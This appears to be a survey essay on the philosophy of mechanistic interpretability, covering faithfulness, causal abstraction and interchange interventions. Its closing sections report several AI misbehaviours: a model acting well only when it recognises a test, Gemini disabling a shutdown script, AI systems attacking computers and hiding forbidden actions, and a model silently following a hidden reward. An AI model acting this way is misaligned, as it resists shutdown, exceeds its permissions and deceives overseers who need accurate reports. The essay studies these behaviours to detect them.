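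Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, gives an account much like Kästner and Crook's and defends it against the objection that a network is not a genuine mechanism. Some philosophers hold that a complete mechanistic explanation must include the physical details of every relevant part, but an artificial neuron is usually an entry in a table of numbers that a chip processes along with many others. Rabiza accepts that explanations of networks leave out the hardware, and classes them as "mechanism sketches", which omit some structural details on purpose. Rabiza also argues that people can define a mechanism by what its parts do, whatever they are made of. For example, a Turing machine is an idealised computer whose computations can be explained by its tape and the device that reads and writes on it, even if nobody builds one.

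An explanation of how GPT-2 picks "Mary" loses little by leaving out the hardware, because the same heads would do the same work on another chip. The hardware matters more when it affects performance, as when someone runs a large model on a phone, and Rabiza allows for such exceptions.

### Four conditions and a definition of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a stricter definition, under which an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

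A model-level explanation concerns the network itself. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a procedure for choosing tokens and perhaps tools such as a search engine. An explanation of a chatbot's answer based on the reasoning it wrote out beforehand is about this larger system, so it is not model-level. Because of this restriction, even a complete explanation of the network may reveal little about a system in which several models work together.

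An ontic explanation refers only to real things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" doesn't qualify, because it refers to real atoms but gives no steps. "The heart exists to pump blood" doesn't qualify either, because it states a purpose and leaves out the process. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" also fails, because it only cites a law. A causal-mechanistic explanation of the expansion would say that the heated atoms vibrate more strongly and so move further apart.

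An explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. If someone claimed that other heads in GPT-2 take over from the name movers whenever they are needed, without specifying which heads or how much they contribute, the claim would be unfalsifiable because it would fit any ablation result. The published circuit is falsifiable, since Wang and colleagues used it to predict that a second mention of Mary would cause errors, and that prediction could have been wrong.

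The causal-mechanistic condition is harder for the circuit to meet, since Wang and colleagues did not explain what the feed-forward layers do or why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". It seems more reasonable to treat these gaps as what Machamer and colleagues call missing arrows in a partly described mechanism than to disqualify the explanation, as a strict reading of the condition would. Kästner and Crook point out that biologists may also need several attempts before they settle on an account of a mechanism.

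An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be wrong about a particular network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore give explanatory faithfulness a formal definition. They assume that a network that generalises, meaning that it does well on data it has not seen, contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour in its own internal computations. They call this the "ur-explanation". An explanation E is faithful to a model M over a set of inputs D to the extent that

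s(i) ≈ x(i) for each layer i and each input in D

where s(i) stands for the activations that E gives for layer i, and x(i) for those that M produces. Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker requirement: a calculator and a child doing long multiplication both get 437 for 19 × 23, but the child's working does not explain how the calculator got there.

The Mary and John explanation falls well short of this standard because it describes where heads attend and how they change the scores but does not predict each layer's full activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a better case in a study of a small network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They acknowledge that some other explanations match less well when researchers check them layer by layer.

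Even a perfect match between explanation and network would not be enough, because a printout of every calculation would match at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that compress what the network does. But a short explanation contains phrases such as "John occurs twice", and someone has to specify which activations correspond to such a phrase before the explanation can be compared with the network. Causal abstraction is one way to specify this.

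Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to defend the claim that researchers can recognise a faithful explanation. According to this argument, a scientific theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least approximately true. Similarly, if an explanation predicts a network's activations at each layer, and those activations pass causal tests of what they represent, the explanation is probably close to the network's own steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which is a more disputed claim.

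A true explanation might still be beyond human understanding. Networks may rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no amount of effort or translation would make intelligible to people. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. The strong form covers everything important to a network's behaviour, provided people have enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form covers most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that either form is true, and they leave others to define exactly which intelligences the conjecture covers. They argue only that interpretability cannot succeed unless the weak form holds.

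The curve detectors are encouraging, because the researchers could describe the algorithm behind 50,000 parameters in a few sentences. But researchers choose what to study, and Wang and colleagues picked their task partly because a simple procedure solves it, so such successes are weak evidence of how much of a network people could understand. Kästner and Crook are hopeful because biologists have often invented new concepts for unfamiliar things. Rabiza is more cautious, noting that explanation tools frequently pick out features too subtle or abstract for people to recognise.

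### What a circuit diagram is

Philosophers who agree that mechanisms explain things still disagree about what the explanation is. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* gives the example of a car crash caused by a cut brake line and a drunk driver. On the ontic view, the cut line and the drunk driver are themselves the explanation, whether or not anyone describes them. On the epistemic view, an explanation is an answer that somebody gives to a question, so unlike a cut brake line, it can be right or wrong. The philosopher William Bechtel objects to the ontic view because "mechanisms do not explain themselves". Its defenders reply that an answer is good only if it identifies the right mechanism in the world.

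*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats a circuit as a description of the underlying mechanism, which is what the heads do in the running model. Researchers also use "circuit" for the heads themselves, and the ambiguity matters when two studies publish different circuits for the same sentence. If a circuit is the mechanism, either one study is mistaken or the model has more than one mechanism for the task. If it is a description, both studies could be accurate, like a road map and a rail map of the same city. On either view, an arrow from one head to another is wrong if the first does not influence the second.

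Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ontic" in a weaker sense than Hochstein does. They require the things in an explanation to be real, but they also want the explanation to be concise and hold that the best one depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. Such an explanation has to be a representation, since the heads and weights themselves are the same for every reader.

If a circuit diagram is a representation, someone has to decide how much detail it needs. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argue that a model explains more when more of its variables correspond to the relevant parts and causes. By this standard, Zhang and colleagues improved the GPT-2 circuit by adding heads that account for most of the errors the original circuit did not reproduce. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that some models in neuroscience explain by leaving the mechanism out. They show why a computation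 is an efficient solution to a problem, regardless of how neurons carry it out. Kaplan and Craver answer that such models are abstract descriptions of mechanisms and that leaving out relevant details limits what they explain.

### Testing whether a part belongs

Biologists need some way of deciding which parts of an organism belong to a given mechanism, and Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, discuss it using a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. A neuron belongs to the mechanism for backing up if three conditions hold:

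- the neuron is part of the worm;
- some change to the neuron's activity changes the worm's backing up;
- some change to the worm's backing up changes the neuron's activity.

A biologist could silence the neuron and see whether the worm still reverses, then touch the worm's head and record whether the neuron fires.

Critics argue that the third condition is incoherent. In Woodward's theory, a cause must be distinct from its effect, but the neuron's firing is part of the worm's backing up. Intervening on the whole to see its effect on the part is like asking whether speaking a sentence causes someone to speak its first half. Kistler (2025) agrees in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* that the requirements on interventions make mutual manipulability impossible.

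Craver and colleagues respond by revising the test. In one experiment, the biologist intervenes on the input, the touch, and records the neuron. In a second, matching experiment, the biologist intervenes on the neuron and records the output, the movement. Both experiments now involve ordinary causes and effects. Together they show that the neuron lies on a causal path between touch and movement. Craver and colleagues hold that being part of the mechanism consists in lying on such a path.

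Circuit studies can meet the revised test unusually well. Researchers can intervene on the input by changing the prompt, and on a part by patching its activation. Wang and colleagues did both when they separated the two signals that the S-inhibition heads send. Activation patching also connects the two interventions, because it inserts a value that the component produces on another prompt. Replacing an activation with zeros doesn't provide this connection.

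Some studies do only the second experiment. Researchers often replace parts of a suspected circuit and observe the output, as Millière and Buckner describe. A component that produced the same signal for every prompt could pass this experiment if later components depended on that signal. It would fail the first experiment because its signal carries no information about the prompt.

The test can also miss parts that matter. Because the backup heads compensate, someone who only ablated the name movers might conclude that they contribute almost nothing. Craver and colleagues offer their test only as a sufficient condition, so a component that fails it may still be part of the mechanism.

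In another respect the test is lenient, because a part can pass it before anyone has worked out what the part does. Some of GPT-2's later feed-forward layers probably belong to the mechanism, since the model fails without them, even though the published circuit does not describe their role.

### What a part does and what it is for

Labels such as "curve detector" and "name mover" assign functions to parts, and philosophers use "function" in two senses. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to whichever capacity of the larger system is being explained. For Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan, function depends on history. A part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there, which for an organ is usually the effect that natural selection favoured. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. The noise has a function in Cummins's sense if the capacity being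 explained is a doctor's ability to detect a faulty valve, but it has none in Wright and Millikan's sense, because the noise is not why animals have hearts. The historical sense also makes malfunction easy to define, since a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping.

Circuit research mostly supports claims about function in Cummins's sense. The experiments on the Mary and John circuit measured what each head contributes to choosing the right name in a finished model, but not how the head came to be there. A head's function in Cummins's sense can easily differ from its historical function. Induction heads, for example, supply a position in this circuit, but training may have produced them because they help to continue repeated patterns of all kinds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes, which is a guess about historical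 function. Ablation can show that these heads lower the score of the right name, but it cannot show that training produced them because they hedge against mistakes.

Training resembles natural selection in that it tends to make weight changes that reduce the network's errors. A head may therefore exist because of what it does, but it could also be a by-product of some other change. Rabiza calls networks "teleofunctional mechanisms", defined by their purposes, because people design computing systems to compute. This may settle what a whole network is for, but it doesn't extend to individual heads, which nobody designed.

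The missing history also affects claims about what activations represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, under which an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent. To test for misrepresentation, researchers run the model on an input without the property and insert an activation that carries the information. The model should then be more likely to treat the input as if it had the property. This test establishes how the model uses the activation. Calling the result a mistake also assumes that the activation is supposed to represent that property, and on Millikan's account, what an activation is supposed to represent depends on how it came to be there.

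A circuit can still be a mechanism without a function of the historical kind, just as riverbank erosion has a mechanism but no purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers now use a minimal definition of a mechanism, which omits function so as to include mechanisms that serve no end. Hochstein likewise notes that recent philosophers of mechanism do not require a mechanism to be "supposed to" do anything.

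A theory of training might supply the missing history. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that interpretability researchers have generally focused more on describing what networks have learned than on explaining how and why the mechanisms form. Exceptions include studies of how induction heads emerge during training and of networks that begin to generalise long after memorising their training data. Simon and colleagues propose a mathematical theory called learning mechanics, which they hope will do for circuits what the theory of evolution does for biology.

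The theory is still at an early stage and is best understood for highly simplified networks. Simon and colleagues expect that extending it to large language models will take considerable time. They also acknowledge that the theory could not answer questions about meaning on its own, because it mainly describes coarse statistics, such as how a network's error falls as the network grows. A law relating error to size, for example, would not explain why a particular head copies names. To investigate that more directly, researchers could save copies of the network throughout training and test when the head begins to copy names and which of the model's abilities improve at the same time.

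## The view that an explanation is a simpler causal model

The procedure "drop the name that occurs twice" is far simpler than anything in GPT-2's weights. If it explains how the model picks "Mary", it must match the network in more than its outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact account of that match. It starts from the need for an algorithm that people can understand and a way to check that the algorithm isn't just a plausible but untested story. On this view, an algorithm explains a network if it is a simplified causal model of the network, so that it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network.

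People usually simplify an explanation by citing only the causes closest to the outcome. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that interpretability researchers can instead follow the whole path from input to output and simplify by describing it in less detail.

### Intervening on the network and on the algorithm

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. To intervene on a variable, a researcher replaces its rule with a fixed value and runs the rest of the model. Algorithms and neural networks both have this form. In a neural network, the variables are activations and the rules are the arithmetic that produces them.

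Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. Call this algorithm H and the network L. A map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

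τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and carries it out on the algorithm. Both routes must give the same values.

On the input (1, 2, 3), the network and the algorithm both output 6. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), stores the state thought to encode S, and puts that state into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, this sets S to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. The output would be 15 if the state encoded the whole sum, and would stay at 6 if the state encoded nothing that the network uses.

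A single successful test is weak evidence, because another hypothesis may predict the same output. If the stored state encoded b + c instead, the output would still be 1 + 11 = 12. Taking the state from a run on (4, 5, 7) separates the two hypotheses, because the first predicts 12 and the second predicts 13. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It takes a state from the network's run on the source input and inserts it into the run on the base input. This is the same operation as activation patching, but the algorithm specifies in advance exactly what the output should be, whereas many patching studies measure only how far the output moves. Hu and colleagues stress that it is easier to show that a component matters than to show what it does, since the same effect may fit several accounts of its role. They recommend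 stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and deriving predictions from it. An interchange intervention tests such a prediction.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that come true:

accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / swaps tried

If the base and source inputs are always identical, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is just how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs. Using different inputs also tests the intermediate steps. A score below 100% means that the algorithm describes the network only approximately, so researchers can use the scores to compare imperfect explanations.

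### What the algorithm leaves out

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under matching interventions without anyone knowing where the network represents each variable of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables and the groups don't overlap. To get from the network to the algorithm, one ignores the network variables that belong to no group, merges each group into a single variable, and merges many activation values into a few, such as "true" and "false".

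Merging values that have the same effect can improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. An explanation that cites a neuron's exact activation can mislead in the same way if any positive value would have had the same effect.

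They checked their definition on a network whose weights they had set by hand. Its input is two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. In the network's first hidden layer, four neurons handle one pair and four handle the other. Three shapes in four positions make 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs for swapping one comparison and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. The algorithm correctly predicted the network's output in every case.

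Geiger and colleagues knew which neurons to group in that network because they had built it. When they instead trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm, so they had to search for the groups.

### Learning the map

Trained networks often spread a variable over several neurons. For example, the adding network could have two neurons, one holding S + c and the other S − c, and read its answer from the first. The activations are then (6, 0) on the input (1, 2, 3) and (15, 3) on (4, 5, 6). Replacing S in the first input with its value from the second should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping the first neuron's activation gives 15 instead, and swapping the second's gives 6, so neither neuron encodes S alone. But S is half the sum of the two activations, and c is half their difference. Setting S to 9 and keeping c at 3 gives the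 activations (12, 6), and the network outputs 12. S corresponds to a diagonal direction in the space of activations, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns that direction into a coordinate that can be swapped alone.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives the swap as a formula, which in simplified notation is

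new state = R⁻¹(kept part of R(base) + inserted part of R(source))

where R is the rotation, and base and source are the activations from the two runs. Researchers choose a layer and the number of rotated coordinates to swap, and leave the network's weights fixed. They carry out many swaps and adjust R little by little to make the outputs that the algorithm predicts more probable. Finally, they measure the accuracy on pairs of inputs that they did not use to find R. Researchers have applied the method to many tasks. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), for example, used it to test whether separate cues from the numbers and the units affect a model's comparison of two quantities.

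The search can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in column addition, using a version of the method that also learns how many coordinates to swap. It examined two checkpoints of a language model, one after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and one after the full post-training. The researchers paired four-digit problems so that swapping the carry into a column should change just one digit of the answer. For example, 2343 + 1325 is 3668, and 2349 + 1329 is 3678. Only the second sum carries a 1 into the tens column, so moving that carry into the first problem should turn 3668 into 3678.

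The best intervention acted on layer 7, just before the model computed the column in question. On new problems, it produced exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the first checkpoint and 12.5% for the second. Scores were also low on the problems used to select the intervention, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so poor transfer alone does not explain the result. The model may still use a carry, since it could encode one non-linearly or spread it over several layers. But the result shows that a learned rotation does not fit every hypothesis.

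### A map that does the computing

A map can also perform part of the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Suppose the first layer of an adding network only stores a, b and c in separate neurons. A rotation can pick out the direction in which a and b increase together. If the value of that coordinate for the input (1, 2, 3) is replaced with its value for (4, 5, 6), the stored numbers become (4, 5, 3) and the network outputs 12, as the hypothesis about S predicts. But the rotation added a and b, since the network has not added anything at this point. The successful swap shows that the later layers use a and b only through their sum.

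A rotation can do little more than form weighted sums. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction, however, requires the map to be a rotation or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that a map then exists that matches the network to any algorithm for its task with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, provided that:

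- the set of possible inputs is countable, like the set of all finite texts;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so that no information about the input disappears;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it;
- the network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
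- the network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly represents different inputs differently. They concede that some networks cannot produce every output, but think this rarely matters in practice.

In the proof, different inputs give different activations, so the map can turn each set of activations into a list of numbers, each of which identifies the whole input. Any one of these numbers is then enough to work out S, or any other variable in any algorithm. Swapping a number between two runs creates a list that no real input would produce, and the map can turn this list back into activations that make the network give whatever output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve the input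 and be capable of giving each answer.

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in explaining what it takes for a brain or other physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer required only a mapping between the system's states and the computation's states under which their transitions match. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount how "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this was too lenient. If any mapping is allowed, even a wall counts as running almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but the theorem shows that the triviality returns unless the mapping is also restricted.

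### Tests on trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and researchers might never find it in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity. The simplest used individual neurons, the next used rotations, and the most complex were neural networks whose calculations could be reversed.

The first experiment used the task of comparing two pairs, with lists of numbers instead of shapes. A small network with three layers of 16 neurons solved it with over 99% accuracy. With a rotation as the map, the match to the obvious algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the results of the comparisons become harder to find there. With the most complex map, this apparent difference vanished, and the match was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, a complex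 map scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Complex maps can also hide differences between algorithms. In another task, the network had to decide whether "A and B, or B and C" was true. One algorithm works out "A and B" and "B and C" separately, while the other works out "A or C" and combines the result with B. When the maps were rotations, the second algorithm matched the network better, especially in later layers. With complex maps, both algorithms scored nearly 100% almost everywhere.

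Sutter and colleagues then tested a simple algorithm for the Mary and John task on Pythia, a family of language models. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver is the second, so the algorithm outputs "Juana". Of the four model sizes they tested, only the two largest learned the task. Yet complex maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

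The maps that researchers can train are less powerful than the theorem allows, though still powerful enough to match an algorithm to an untrained language model. A third algorithm for comparing pairs simply copies the first item and does all the rest in one step. According to the theorem, a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, but every map the researchers trained scored about 50%. When they trained a complex map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise a small set but did not learn a general rule.

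### Which maps to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that, in the largest Pythia model they tested, a linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers could not give a formal reason for preferring them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests they too can learn part of the task.

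Restricting the map also assumes that networks encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some do not, including studies of syntax in language models and of sequences in recurrent networks, which read their input step by step. In these cases, a linear search could miss a variable that the network uses.

Requiring maps to be linear reduces but does not eliminate the risk of finding a variable that isn't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps may link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable in a hypothesis. In one of its tests, a linear map more flexible than a rotation found a spurious pathway through which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. But plain rotations failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility. The paper recommends trying more flexible maps when simple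 ones fail, and then checking whether the apparent causal pathway is parasitic.

Another remedy is to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to train it. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which maps are admissible is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues' results support this. Their successful test on untrained Pythia models used new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in the sentences used to train the map. When they repeated the test on the largest model with new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained version. On the trained version, a complex map still scored perfectly and a linear one fairly well.

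The complex map's score distinguished a network that had learned the task from an untrained one only when the names were new. The map for the untrained network had probably learned to recognise particular names, since a random network preserves enough information to identify them. Testing on held-out sentences is therefore not enough. The new inputs should differ from the training examples in ways that would make a map that had memorised those examples fail, while leaving the hypothesis about the network unchanged.

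This remedy is also limited, because the experiment covers one model and one task, and a flexible map could in principle learn a general way of solving the task by itself. Researchers can check for this by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the match is just as good there, it isn't evidence that training produced the algorithm.

A third approach counts the map as part of the explanation. The algorithm "compare the two pairs, then compare the results" is short, but it explains little about a network if a second network is needed to find those comparisons. In the largest Pythia model, only the deeper maps matched the algorithm well early in training. By the end, a single-layer map was enough. The complete explanation, algorithm and map together, therefore became simpler as the model learned the task, which comparing the best scores would not show.

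Researchers have no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Those who train probes face the same problem, since a powerful probe may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and penalising probes that need a long description. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate about probes was never resolved, and advise researchers to choose a map case by case. A linear map is reasonable if there is independent reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, it seems best to report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity and to include tests on unfamiliar inputs.

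### A relation between two models

Treating explanation as a relation between two causal models makes a short explanation testable. "John occurs twice" becomes a variable that is either true or false, and the map specifies which activations count as each value. Researchers can also count the cases where an explanation fails. For example, sentences that repeat both names would lower the score of the three-step procedure for the Mary and John task. Geiger and colleagues extend the framework to other methods, describing ablation, sparse autoencoders and even LIME, which uses only inputs and outputs, as ways of testing or building a simpler causal model.

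One explanation of this kind can also apply to several networks. Two networks with different weights, or even different designs, may both compute S before adding c. Researchers can then state what the networks have in common without pairing up their neurons.

A simpler causal model may omit the parts and activities that Machamer and colleagues require of a mechanism. The equation "S = a + b" specifies how S depends on a and b, but not how the neurons add them. One network might add the digits column by column and another might look up the answer in a stored table, and both could pass the same tests. The difference matters to someone who wants to repair an error in the addition. The framework allows for more detail, because an abstraction of an abstraction is itself an abstraction of the original network. Researchers could describe the attention heads in one model and the algorithm in another,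 and test each model against the more detailed level below it. But a high score for the algorithm alone does not show how the attention heads carry it out.

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that what a state represents depends partly on its role in the computation, which also makes representation relative to an algorithm. The rules for acceptable maps therefore limit what researchers can say a network represents. If any map were allowed, they could say that almost any state represents almost anything.

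Both models in the comparison describe the network, and Hu and colleagues warn that a network may use computations unlike those that generated its training data. If researchers labelled a variable in the storm-forecasting network "air pressure", they would still need to compare it with pressure measurements. Even a close match would not show whether the atmosphere produces storms in the way the algorithm produces forecasts.

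## The view that complete reverse engineering is the wrong aim

The circuit for "Mary" and "John" covers only one kind of sentence in a small model. Explaining everything a current model does in the same detail would take an enormous number of such studies. Two of the teams best placed to attempt this, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have turned mainly to other work. They prefer to judge interpretability by what it lets people do, such as catching a misbehaving model, rather than by how much of a network it decodes.

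### Google DeepMind's change of course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that affect whether artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work) turns out well. It measures progress with proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for what researchers hope to do with future ones.

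In their main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers then used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. According to Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, they compared the activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The researchers needed only one pair of prompts and did not have to identify the circuit the model uses to recognise tests.

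DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on a more ambitious method, sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. The team hoped to make any activation readable, and measured progress by how closely the model's performance with the rewritten activations matched its original performance. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given error implied about the method's usefulness.

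Proxy tasks were more informative. The team predicted that a classifier built on sparse autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing selected knowledge from models. They were more useful when researchers did not know what to look for. For example, they revealed features that respond to names the model can provide facts about. Steering with these features could make a model produce made-up answers instead of "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to easy questions. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good for generating hypotheses, but that simple probes and steering work better once researchers know which concept they want.

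Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems one at a time, and a message warned that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

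Nanda and colleagues also doubt that complete reverse engineering is achievable. Networks often compensate for an ablation, as GPT-2's backup heads do, which makes the results hard to interpret. The errors of sparse autoencoders show no sign of disappearing, and networks designed to be interpretable remain too expensive at the scale of the best models. They call the ambitious programme "one bet among several" rather than useless. They also accept that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only caught a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

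### Anthropic's reasons

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

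Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown, but it may not be enough for later models. Lindsey therefore sees a growing need for methods that inspect activations directly, whereas the DeepMind team stresses how much researchers can learn without such methods.

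Another reason to reject complete reverse engineering as the aim is that some important tasks don't obviously require a complete account of the network. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

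### Translating activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for reading a network's state without tracing a circuit. It uses two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one activation vector from the residual stream at a single token and layer, and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and is trained to reproduce the vector. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be less accurate, so training the pair for accuracy should lead the verbalizer to describe what the vector contains.

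The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the vector was taken. The verbalizer initially writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore have another model summarize snippets of text and use these summaries for the first stage of training. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary.

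In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns z into its own estimate of h. The error is the squared distance between the two:

error = ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor's weights change so as to reduce this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that led to small errors. A further penalty helps to keep the text readable. The overall score is

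1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

so that 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. The warm-up with summaries gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training gives 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have already helped researchers find a fault in training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. When this happened, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began, and sometimes before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers suspected that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English but their answers had not, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

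Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" by ending the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the edit worked only about half the time.

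This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the instructions given before the conversation) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not contain the new answer, so it probably altered how the model represented the reward.

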